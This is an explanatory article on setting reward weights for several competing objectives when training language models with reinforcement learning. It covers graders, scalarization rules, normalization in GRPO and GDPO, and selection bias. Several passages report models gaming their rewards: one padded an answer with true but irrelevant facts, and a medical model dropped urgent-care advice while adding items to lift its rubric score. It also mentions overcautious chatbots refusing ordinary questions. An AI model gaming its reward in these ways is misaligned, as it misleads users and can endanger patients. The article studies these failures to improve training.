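# Choosing reward weights for competing objectives without overfitting to the evaluation benchmarks

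## Training a language model on several rewards at once

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities that depend on all the text before it. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a huge collection of writing, then train it on examples of good answers so that it follows instructions. Many then add a stage of reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes answers, a program gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

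Developers usually want several qualities in an answer. *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) describes a customer-service chatbot that should answer accurately, refuse dangerous requests, admit uncertainty, be brief and keep to the company's tone. These qualities can conflict, since a thorough explanation is longer and an overcautious chatbot turns away customers with ordinary questions. Each quality is an objective. If each objective has its own reward, someone must choose the reward weights, which are the numbers that set how much each reward counts during training.

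In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant at Meta to answer factual questions at length, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Before the training, the model's answer to "What is the Bellevue Hospital Center?" ran to several sections and looked authoritative, but it invented a founder and a figure for yearly emergency visits, and it described the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist on the staff. The team had three competing objectives: fewer inventions, no loss of detail, and answers that still addressed the question.

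### Policy, reward and grader

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the model is a policy: a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a given prompt. Training repeats a short cycle. The policy receives a batch of prompts and writes answers, the answers get their rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the quantity to maximize as

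average reward − β × drift from the reference model

The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. Drift measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the copy's, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes drift. Without this penalty, training can produce strange text that scores well but that the reference model would almost never have written.

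A grader turns an answer into a score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists code, language models and people as the usual graders. Code works when a program can check the result, as with arithmetic or software. Long factual answers can't be checked this way, so developers mostly rely on language models with access to a search engine. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) introduced a widely used grader of this kind. It goes through an answer sentence by sentence and extracts the claims that evidence could confirm or refute, leaving out advice, opinion and fiction. It then searches Google for each claim, and a language model reads up to ten results and marks the claim as supported or unsupported. "Unsupported" covers both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that it leaves open. Human annotators sometimes disagree on these labels too. When three of them checked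 the same 50 claims against search results, they agreed unanimously on 82% of them.

Developers can use one grader during training and a different one to evaluate the finished model. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, which was far too slow for training. Chen and colleagues wrote a parallel version that takes less than five seconds, trained with it, and kept the original for evaluation.

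Their training algorithm was a variant of group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt, the policy writes several answers (four for Chen and colleagues), and the grader scores them all. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score; the original version also divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. The update makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. If four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, the average is 0.7, and the update uses the differences +0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.1.

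### Precision, coverage and helpfulness

Precision is the share of an answer's claims that are correct or supported. With T claims in the answer, S of them supported,

precision = S / T

Coverage, which many papers call recall, is the share of the wanted information that the answer contains:

coverage = wanted facts in the answer / all wanted facts

The difficulty lies in the denominator, because somebody has to say what the wanted facts are. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, build a list for each question: they retrieve documents, extract short factual statements, and have a language model rate each statement for relevance to the question and importance to the topic. Others consider the attempt hopeless for open-ended questions. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a complete set of expected facts infeasible and falls back on a formula that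 Song and colleagues also use:

recall at K = min(1, S / K)

Here K is the number of supported claims that earns full marks. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models under comparison, so a model's score depends partly on which other models are included. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that changing the pool of models could shift a K-based score by more than 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for the same answers. Chen and colleagues drop K as semi-arbitrary and instead report S, the number of supported claims, as "detail level".

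Helpfulness is the hardest of the three to pin down, and the common solution is a comparison. A judge, usually another language model, sees two answers to the same question, one from the model under test and one from a baseline, and picks the better one. Over a set of questions,

win rate = questions on which the judge picks the tested model / all questions

A win rate above 50% means the judge picks the tested model's answer more often than the baseline's. During training, the same comparison gives a single answer a reward of 1 if it beats the baseline's and 0 if it does not.

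The following invented numbers show how these measures score four answers to the Bellevue question. The list has 20 wanted facts, and K is 20.

| Answer | Claims (T) | Supported (S) | Wanted facts included | Precision | Coverage | Recall at K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence: it is a hospital in New York City | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Short and careful | 12 | 10 | 9 | 83% | 45% | 50% |
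| Long and detailed | 30 | 18 | 14 | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| Long and true, but about hospitals in general | 40 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The one-sentence answer has perfect precision but is nearly useless. The answer about hospitals in general is worse, yet it gets perfect scores on both precision and recall at K, because both metrics count supported claims regardless of what they are about. Chen and colleagues saw this problem in their early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes is, their model replied that he is an immigration attorney, added that it had few details about his work, and then recited many correct facts about immigration law. A helpfulness reward is meant to keep such answers from receiving a high total reward.

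### Why the objectives compete

A model is more likely to be right about some facts than others. Suppose it can state ten facts about Bellevue with a 95% chance of being right on each, and twenty more with a 60% chance. If it stops after the first ten, its expected precision is 95%, with 9.5 supported claims. If it states all thirty, the expected number of supported claims rises to 21.5, but expected precision falls to 72%. A reward for precision alone therefore favors stopping after ten, while a reward for the number of supported claims favors stating all thirty.

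Training can make a model's answers more precise while reducing how much they say. In a preliminary stage, Chen and colleagues had the model write ten answers to each training question, with written reasoning before each answer, and then trained it to imitate the most precise of the ten. Average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, while the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Amatya and colleagues report a more extreme case. They tested FAITH, a method whose training data consists of short questions with short answers, on requests for biographies. The resulting model's replies averaged 0.6 claims. Its precision of 37.4% was the highest of the six models compared, but its recall was 1.9%. The untrained model had a precision of 35.1% and a recall of 47.2%.

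A model does not always have to trade precision for coverage. Jafari and colleagues compared six models and saw the trade-off only in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which wrote at excessive length. On LongFact, a benchmark of questions that call for long answers, that model made about eight claims for every listed fact and reached 44.4% coverage with 28.6% precision. GPT-4o mini made about five claims per listed fact, and its coverage was nearly as high, at 42.6%, while its precision was ten points higher. A model that knows more, or that picks its facts better, can improve both. The weights matter most once a model can no longer improve one without lowering the other.

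### Benchmarks and the three uses of data

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers. It is a proxy for an ability the developer cares about, which measurement specialists call the construct. An evaluation suite here means the set of benchmarks on which a developer compares models. Chen and colleagues used a suite of six benchmarks, all requiring long factual answers. One has 183 requests for biographies, and another has 532 hard questions from real conversations with chatbots.

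Data can serve three purposes in a project like this. Training data supplies the prompts that the policy answers while the algorithm adjusts its parameters. Chen and colleagues generated about 7,000 training prompts with a language model, 4,000 of them for reinforcement learning. Developers use a selection set to compare finished models and choose one. They use a held-out set only after making all their choices, to estimate how good the chosen model is.

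A dataset's role depends on how a team uses it. A benchmark published as a test set becomes a selection set as soon as a team uses its scores to choose between models.

### The selection loop

No formula tells a developer in advance which reward weights will give the best assistant. The usual procedure is trial and comparison:

1. Choose several candidate sets of reward weights.
2. Train one model with each set, from the same starting point. The weights and the model that comes out of them together make one setting.
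3. Let every trained model answer the questions in the evaluation suite, and grade the answers.
4. Look at the scores, pick new weights where they seem promising, and repeat until time or money runs out.
5. Keep the setting with the best scores and publish them.

Chen and colleagues trained a language model on the sum of three rewards, for precision, detail and helpfulness. They fixed the weight on precision at 1 and varied the weights on detail (λ) and helpfulness (μ). They report only five settings, with λ at 0, 0.01 or 0.1 and μ at 0 or 0.1, but the runs need a lot of hardware. Training used 32 high-end GPUs, with 8 more to run models alongside it and another 32 for the fact-checking grader.

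Their main model has λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, so it received no separate reward for detail. Compared with the starting model, average precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0, and the win rate was 54.4%. The headline results use the same six benchmarks as the comparison of the five settings, so they may include selection bias, the amount by which the best observed score overstates true performance because it was chosen for being the best.

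An outside group, Amatya and colleagues, tried to repeat the result with the same kind of reward and fell short. On biographies, precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, but supported claims dropped from 12.1 to 10.9. However, they could run only a tenth of the original training steps, so their result is weak evidence of how the full recipe performs.

### Reward weights and scoring weights

The last step of the loop is to choose the setting with the best scores. With several objectives, there is often no single best setting until someone decides how much each score matters. Scoring weights express that decision as numbers. They are easy to confuse with reward weights because both assign importance to the same objectives. Reward weights are used during training, so changing them produces a different model, whereas changing the scoring weights alters only the ranking of finished models.

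Suppose one setting of the Bellevue assistant reaches 70% precision and 40% coverage, and another reaches 60% precision and 55% coverage. If both objectives count equally, the averages are 55 and 57.5, and the second setting wins. If precision counts for 70% of the score and coverage for 30%, the same two settings score 61 and 58.5, and the first wins. The right scoring weights depend on what the assistant is for. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of public evaluation bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the example of hiring software. A company afraid of missing strong candidates will put recall first, while one that wants to filter out unqualified applicants will put precision first.

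Teams often apply scoring weights without writing them down. Many factuality papers rank models by F1, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, or 2PR / (P + R). The formula treats the two symmetrically and gives a low score if either is low, which implies a judgment about what users need, even if nobody on the project made it deliberately. Anthropic describes different rules for tasks with several graders, requiring either that the combined score reach a threshold or that every grader pass the answer. A plain average over benchmarks also weights the results implicitly. In Chen and colleagues' suite, the set of 183 biographies and the set of 532 chatbot questions each make up one sixth of the average, so one biography counts almost three times as much as one chatbot question.

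Chen and colleagues did state one such judgment openly. They describe the setting with λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1 as an equally reasonable alternative to their main model for anyone who would accept slightly lower precision and some loosely related information in exchange for more detail.

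## Combining several rewards into one number

The update step in reinforcement learning needs one number per answer to determine which answers in a group beat the average. A developer comparing finished models has the same problem when each model has several scores. Any rule that turns several rewards into one number is called a scalarization. Its form, such as a sum or a product, and its weights both affect which answer scores highest.

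Two invented answers to the Bellevue question illustrate this. Answer A is cautious and leaves out a lot, with a precision of 0.95 and a coverage of 0.30. Answer B scores 0.70 on both.

### The main forms

Most developers use a weighted sum, which multiplies each reward r by its weight w and adds the results:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

With weights of 0.5 each, A scores 0.625 and B scores 0.70. With 0.8 on precision and 0.2 on coverage, A scores 0.82 and B still scores 0.70, so the order reverses. If w is the weight on precision, the two answers tie when 0.95w + 0.30(1 − w) = 0.70, which gives w of about 0.615. A scores higher only when w is above that value.

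A weighted product uses the weights as exponents:

R = r₁^w₁ × r₂^w₂ × … × rₖ^wₖ

When rewards are multiplied, the product is zero if any one of them is zero, and Paunova notes that this form heavily penalizes a single failure. A gate is a harsher version that multiplies the other rewards by 1 if the answer meets some requirement and by 0 if it does not. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) grades answers with a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria, and sets the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two essential criteria.

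The weighted harmonic mean of precision P and coverage R is known as F-beta:

F_β = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

Coverage counts as β times as important as precision. Setting β to 1 gives F1. Setting it to 0.5 gives precision a weight of 0.8 and coverage a weight of 0.2.

A lexicographic order ranks the objectives by priority and uses a lower one only to break ties on those above it, the way a dictionary orders words letter by letter. If precision comes first, coverage matters only between answers with equal precision.

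| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.70 | B |
| Weighted sum, 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.70 | A |
| Weighted product, 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.534 | 0.70 | B |
| Weighted product, 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.754 | 0.70 | A |
| F1 (harmonic mean, 0.5 and 0.5) | 0.456 | 0.70 | B |
| F0.5 (harmonic mean, 0.8 and 0.2) | 0.663 | 0.70 | B |
| Gate at coverage 0.5, then weighted sum, 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.70 | B |
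| Lexicographic, precision first | 0.95 on precision | 0.70 on precision | A |

Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 make A the winner in a sum and B the winner in a harmonic mean. A statement such as "precision counts four times as much as coverage" therefore means little until the form is known. (Other forms exist, such as Tchebycheff scalarization, which looks only at the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal result.)

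Lexicographic rewards are easy to get wrong in practice. *EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a method for training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write research proposals. A judge model checks each proposal against nine yes-or-no criteria. Five are primary and concern scientific rigor, such as feasibility and method. The other four are secondary: layout, writing, innovation and length. The reward is

- the number of primary criteria met, if the proposal meets at least four of them;
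- the number of all criteria met, otherwise.

Despite its name, this rule does not produce a lexicographic order. A proposal that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria gets 7, while a perfect proposal gets 5. With yes-or-no criteria, an ordinary weighted sum would produce that order if it gave 5 points for each primary criterion and 1 for each secondary one. Meeting three primary and four secondary criteria would then give 19 points, and meeting four primary criteria alone would give 20.

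The formula also gives no credit for length or innovation once a proposal meets four primary criteria. After one round of feedback, the trained model met the length limits in 18% of cases, compared with 33% for the untrained model with the same kind of feedback. Its innovation score was slightly higher than the untrained model's (47% compared with 41%) but well below the 60% of Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger model. It improved on all five primary criteria, most clearly on method, from 39% to 58%.

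### How far one objective can make up for another

A weighted sum has a fixed exchange rate between objectives. With weights of 0.8 on precision and 0.2 on coverage, four extra points of coverage make up for one lost point of precision, whether coverage is 5% or 95%. In a product or harmonic mean, the rate depends on the answer's current scores, and the lower-scoring objective counts for more. With equal weights, a small gain in coverage at A's position is worth about 3 times as much as the same gain in precision under the product (P/R), and about 10 times as much under F1 (the square of P/R). At B's position, equal small gains in coverage and precision are worth the same under all three forms.

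The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building the indices that rank countries, points out that a weight in a sum or a weighted product sets how much gain in one indicator makes up for a loss in another, although people usually think of it as the indicator's importance. If an index-builder thinks that no amount of economic growth can make up for environmental damage, neither form is suitable.

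Gates and lexicographic orders limit this kind of compensation, but both have drawbacks. A precision-first order would rank an answer with a precision of 0.951 and a coverage of 0.05 above A. With a gate, if all four answers in a GRPO group fail the requirement during training, they all get 0. None is then above the group's average, so the group's rewards provide no learning signal.

The best evidence that the form matters comes from medical advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a weighted sum of rubric criteria and tested it on HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model's score on the benchmark's detailed criteria, the kind it had trained on, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of criteria, which physicians had agreed on and which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Those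 criteria measure whether the answer gets the main decision right for the patient, such as whether it clearly states an urgent referral. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

The incentive was visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the summed reward changed. Naming an extra item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as paraphrasing could change it. So a model could leave out the hard decision and more than make up the lost points by naming extra items.

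Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if every criterion in it is met. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels its credit. Suppose a group has three criteria, and the model has an independent 20% chance of satisfying each of the other two. Satisfying the third then adds, on average, only 4% of the group's weight. If the chances are 90%, it adds 81%. The reward thus favors completing a group over satisfying criteria scattered across groups. ProRubric reached 35.0 on the detailed criteria and 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, beating the plain sum on both. It was still far below the untrained model's 54.1, perhaps partly because the group scores are added up, so a good result in one group can still offset a failure in another.

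### Where the weights come from

The simplest source of weights is a developer's judgement. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write between 7 and 20 criteria for each training question and label each one. The team then set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. They also tried giving a judge model the whole checklist and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall, and they describe fixed weighted sums as potentially brittle. However, the single rating still depends on how the judge model weights each criterion, and nobody can see those weights.

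Some benchmarks have specialists set the weights. For *PRBench*, a set of finance and law questions, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals to write the rubrics. For each criterion, the professional first picked one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then chose a whole-number weight from that level's range on a scale of −10 to 10. Experts may still use such scales differently. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) reports that some of its raters gave high importance to most statements while others reserved it for a few, so the weights are not directly comparable across rubrics.

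If every criterion has the same weight, a category with twenty criteria counts ten times as much as a category with two. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of financial spreadsheets, avoids this by fixing each category's total weight and then dividing it among that category's criteria.

Other methods calculate weights from the rewards themselves. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, trained a model to summarize several documents at once. One reward measured how well the summary's topics matched those of the sources, using a harmonic mean of coverage and precision, and the other measured how close the summary came to a target length. A reward that varies a lot from answer to answer would dominate a plain sum, so the team divided by the standard deviation σ, a measure of that variation:

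weight of a reward = (factor / σ) / (sum of factor / σ over all rewards)

Suppose the standard deviation σ is 0.05 for the topic reward and 0.20 for the length reward. With both factors at 1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, which gives the two rewards equal influence. The team wanted topics to count for more, so they set the topic factor to 2, which would change the weights in this example to about 0.89 and 0.11. The standard deviations only put the rewards on a common scale, so the team had to choose this factor separately. They describe it as reflecting the priorities of the task and chose its value by performance on development data.

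Putting rewards on a common scale does not always help. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied judges that score each criterion on a continuous scale. They define a criterion's gain as the average score of answers that satisfy it minus the average score of answers that do not. A criterion's actual influence is its weight times its gain, so under equal weights, a criterion with a gain of 30 counts three times as much as one with a gain of 10. When the team equalized the gains for one judge, the share of answer groups it ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gain also magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores.

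Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, use a different statistic, the entropy of a rule's ratings:

H = −Σ p × log p

Here p is the share of answers that receive a given score. Entropy is zero if a rule gives every answer the same score and highest if all scores are equally common. ENCORE gives rules with lower entropy more weight:

weight of rule k = e^(−Hₖ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(−Hⱼ/τ)

The team set τ, which controls how strongly entropy affects the weights, to 2. With this setting, two rules with entropies of 0.5 and 1.5 would get weights of about 0.62 and 0.38.

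The justification is empirical. The team had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of answers on ten safety rules, where people had already preferred one answer in each pair. Rules with higher entropy were less accurate predictors of the preferred answer. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset, −0.96 on another and −0.93 on the two combined, though each figure rests on only ten rules. On the safety tasks of RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, ENCORE reached 88.5%, compared with 85.5% for equal weights, 84.2% for random weights and 86.0% for a learned gate. Most of the advantage over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%.

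Entropy can help indicate how reliably a rule's scores track people's choices, but it doesn't measure how important the rule is. For example, a privacy rule could be hard to score and still be the rule a hospital cares about most.

The learned gate in that comparison goes back to ArmoRM, a reward model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) presented in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They considered fixed weights too rigid, since safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and hardly at all when it asks for help with math. ArmoRM predicts ratings on 19 objectives. A small neural network, also called a gate although it does not switch rewards on and off like the gates above, reads the prompt and produces a set of weights that sum to 1. The team trained this network on ten datasets of paired answers using the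 Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

probability that people prefer answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (R₁ − R₂)))

Here R₁ and R₂ are the combined scores of the two answers, and β is a scaling factor (unrelated to the β in F-beta). Training adjusts the weights to make the preferred answers more probable. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the conventional reward model it started from.

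The last source of weights is a search over results. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for making AI agents safer, gives each group of criteria a weight between 0 and 3. Its developers chose the weights with an ablation study, which compares versions of a system with parts changed or removed. Li, Chen and colleagues criticize earlier work on reward models, including HelpSteer2, for searching for weights on the benchmark itself, which can leak information from the test into the model. Such a search has another limitation that would remain even with an unlimited, noise-free benchmark.

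### Why a search cannot replace the value judgement

A search over benchmark results can't determine by itself how much each objective should count, for the following reasons.

1. **Choosing reward weights by benchmark takes one overall score.** The developer has to rank the trained models, and they will usually have different strengths. The exception is a model that is at least as good as the others on everything, which wins under any reasonable score.
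2. **One overall score needs scoring weights.** A plain average has them too. As the OECD handbook puts it, equal weighting "does not mean 'no weights'".
3. **Measuring the models does not fix the scoring weights.** A test can establish that one model has a precision of 0.95 and a coverage of 0.30. It cannot establish how many missing facts are as bad as one false claim. The handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements", whichever method produces them.
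4. **So the search moves the value judgement and does not remove it.** The judgement is now in the scoring weights, and the search passes it on to the reward weights.

Suppose two settings of the reward weights produce models that perform like answers A and B. A search that scores the models with equal weights on the objectives will select the setting that produced B, while one that uses weights of 0.8 and 0.2 will select the setting that produced A. Both searches work correctly, and their results differ because their users prioritize the objectives differently.

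Benchmarks can be combined without explicit numerical weights by treating each one as a voter that ranks the models, though giving each benchmark one vote still weights them equally. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) discusses this idea and notes that adding or removing one model can change how the others compare.

The category weights in RewardBench's overall score can change which model ranks higher. Four categories have a weight of 1, and a fifth category, made up of older test sets, has a weight of 0.5. With these weights, ArmoRM scored 89.0, just behind a far larger reward model from the HelpSteer2 project, which scored 89.3. If all five categories counted equally, ArmoRM would lead by 87.5 to 87.1.

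Many rankings change less than this when the weights change. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking tasks, recalculated its leaderboard under several other sets of weights, and no model moved by more than one place. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), a benchmark with four constants set by judgement, the same four models stayed at the top under every rule tested, but the order of the first three depended on the weights. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, also finds many close differences unresolved and shows that the choice of scoring rule can change which system wins.

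These results give limited reassurance when choosing reward weights. Models on a public leaderboard differ in general ability, and a much stronger model tends to win on most criteria, so it usually ranks higher however those criteria are weighted. The candidates in a search over reward weights usually share a starting model and training data. They differ mainly in how they trade one objective against another, so their ranking is more likely to depend on the scoring weights.

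### Can people's preferences supply the scoring weights?

One objection is that value judgements can be measured too. A developer can show people pairs of answers, record which ones they prefer, and fit the weights that best predict their choices. If someone judges by a weighted sum and can't decide between A and B, their precision weight must be about 0.615. If they prefer B, it must be lower. With enough such choices, the scoring weights would be an empirical result, and a search that uses them would no longer depend on the developer's taste. The OECD handbook lists several similar methods, including opinion polls and an exercise in which experts divide a fixed number of points among the indicators.

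Data about models cannot determine the scoring weights, but data about people can do a lot to inform them. Even that data cannot settle whose preferences to use or how to combine them. Suppose doctors give precision a weight of 0.8 and patients give it 0.4. On a panel with equal numbers of each, the average weight is 0.6, and model B wins with 0.70 against 0.69. If doctors make up 60% of the panel, the average is 0.64, and model A wins with about 0.72, although the doctors' and patients' preferences are the same in both cases.

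People may also prefer an answer for reasons that the developer does not want to reward. A reader who compares two answers about Bellevue Hospital can see that one has more detail but may not notice that the founder it names is made up. Preferences gathered this way would understate how much the reader cares about precision.

Most of ArmoRM's 19 objectives correlated strongly with length, so any mixture of them would have favored long answers. Wang and colleagues regarded this as a bias and subtracted a penalty from each objective, chosen so that the objective's correlation with the verbosity rating became zero on a reference dataset. They may well have been right, but they could not tell from the ratings whether people valued the extra length or were misled by it, so they had to decide that themselves.

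Learning the weights from people's preferences leaves much of the judgement to the people asked, but the developer still decides whom to ask and which of their tastes to discount. This can be an improvement, especially if the developer makes those decisions before seeing how the candidate models score. A developer who has already seen the scores can easily find a reason for weights that favor the model they already like.

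## What a reward weight controls in training

A weighted sum scores each answer with a fixed exchange rate between objectives. With weights of 0.8 on precision and 0.2 on coverage, an answer that loses a point of precision scores higher only if it gains more than four points of coverage. Training does not follow this rule, because each update depends on the differences among the answers that the model happens to write, and those differences vary with the model and the grader.

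When two rewards have equal weights, the one whose scores vary more has more influence, whether they vary because of its units or because the answers really differ. If a grader gives all four answers in a group the same precision score of 0.9, precision has no effect on how the answers compare, however large its weight.

### Weight, spread and correlation

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derived a formula for how one small update changes each objective. The change in an objective's average reward is roughly the step size times the covariance between that reward and the combined reward R. Covariance is positive if two quantities tend to rise and fall together across the answers to a prompt, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. For a weighted sum,

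cov(rₘ, R) = w₁ cov(rₘ, r₁) + w₂ cov(rₘ, r₂) + … + wₖ cov(rₘ, rₖ)

One of these terms pairs the reward with itself and equals the reward's weight times its variance (the square of its standard deviation). The other terms depend on the other rewards and their weights.

Suppose two models train with weights of 0.5 on precision and 0.5 on coverage (all numbers here are invented). In both models, the rewards have a correlation of −0.5, so more complete answers tend to be less precise. The models differ only in how much their answers vary.

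| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of precision | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation of coverage | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Covariance of precision and coverage | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Covariance of precision with R | −0.00125 | +0.0025 |
| Covariance of coverage with R | +0.0175 | +0.0025 |

With the same weights, the next update lowers precision in model 1 and raises it in model 2. Precision rises only if its weight exceeds 2/3 in model 1 or 1/3 in model 2. Replacing the grader could have the same effect as replacing the model, because a new grader can also change the spread of the scores.

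### Normalizing each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, showed that the original GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation discards information when there are several rewards. Its example has two answers and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1. GRPO converts these totals into advantages, which set the direction and strength of the update. Here the advantages are −0.7071 and 0.7071. If the second answer earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2. Each total's distance from the mean doubles, but so does the standard deviation, so the advantages don't change. An answer that satisfies both objectives is therefore reinforced no more strongly than one that satisfies a single objective.

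The same arithmetic can erase most of the information in a weight. Suppose one answer earns only the first reward and the other earns only the second. The first answer wins narrowly with weights of 1 and 0.99, and by a wide margin with weights of 1 and 0.01. In both cases, GRPO assigns the first answer an advantage of +0.7071 and the second −0.7071. In a group of two, the weights determine which answer wins but not by how much, though larger groups preserve more of the difference.

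GDPO normalizes each reward within the group, then applies the weights and adds the results. The totals of 0 and 1 still give advantages of ±0.7071, but 0 and 2 now give ±1.4142. In the case with unequal weights, the advantages become about ±0.007 and ±0.70. Finally, GDPO rescales the advantages over the whole batch of prompts so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger.

This removes the effect of units and spread but not the effect of correlation. In the example above, precision would now rise in both models if its weight exceeded 1/3.

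Liu and colleagues tested the method on tool calling, in which a model has to call outside programs correctly and in a set format. Over five training runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy with 80.7% of answers correctly formatted, while GRPO averaged 30.2% and 76.3%. Omitting the division, as some later variants of GRPO do, also separates the two cases in the example, but in this experiment the model trained that way never learned the format and scored 0% on it. GDPO does not always do better than GRPO. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared them on a newer version of the same benchmark, and GDPO was ahead with a 1.5-billion-parameter model (33.8% against 32.6%) but slightly behind with a 3-billion-parameter one (35.6% against 36.3%).

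### An experiment with the weight on length

Liu and colleagues also tested whether changing a weight changes the trade-off. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a model that writes long chains of reasoning, on competition mathematics with two rewards. The correctness reward was 1 for a right final answer, and the length reward was 1 for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and set the length weight to 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25.

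Halving the length weight barely relaxed the pressure to be brief, so the weights did not act like an exchange rate. Before training, 85.6% of the model's answers on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, exceeded the length limit. After training with GRPO, the share was 2.1% at a weight of 1.0, 2.5% at 0.75 and 2.3% at 0.5. It rose clearly only at 0.25, to 4.9%.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, since writing less is much easier to learn than solving harder problems. A smaller model in the same study reached almost the full length reward within about 100 of 500 training steps. GRPO's division probably also contributes. If a problem is too hard for the model, all the answers in a group are wrong and only their length rewards differ. The division then cancels the length weight, so a weight of 0.25 pushes toward short answers just as strongly as a weight of 1.0.

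The team then paid the length reward only for correct answers:

conditioned length reward = 1 if the answer is correct and within the limit, otherwise 0

Groups with no correct answer no longer push the model toward shorter answers. Every correct answer gets a higher total than every wrong one at any positive weight, and length matters only among correct answers. The table gives the share of AIME answers over the limit.

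| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 51.2% | 32.8% |

With GDPO and a weight of 1.0, conditioning raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%; the model scored 55.4% before training. On MATH, which has easier problems, accuracy stayed at 93.9%, and the share of overlong answers rose only from 0.1% to 1.4%. With GRPO, conditioning raised AIME accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3%, but MATH accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.2% and the share of overlong MATH answers rose from 0.5% to 2.7%.

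Liu and colleagues conclude that weights become more predictable once the easy reward depends on the hard one. The direction of the effect supports this, since every reduction in the weight now produced more long answers, but the size of the effect is still hard to predict. With GDPO, almost all of the change on AIME came between 1.0 and 0.75, and cutting the weight from 0.75 to 0.25 added less than one percentage point. This edition of AIME also has only 30 problems, so with 16 answers to each, one percentage point is about five answers.

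### When one objective falls while the others rise

Cross-objective interference is Lu and Jiang's term for training that improves some objectives while another gets worse. Their formal test requires an objective to fall from its peak by more than the noise and by more than 15% of its observed range, while at least one other objective improves.

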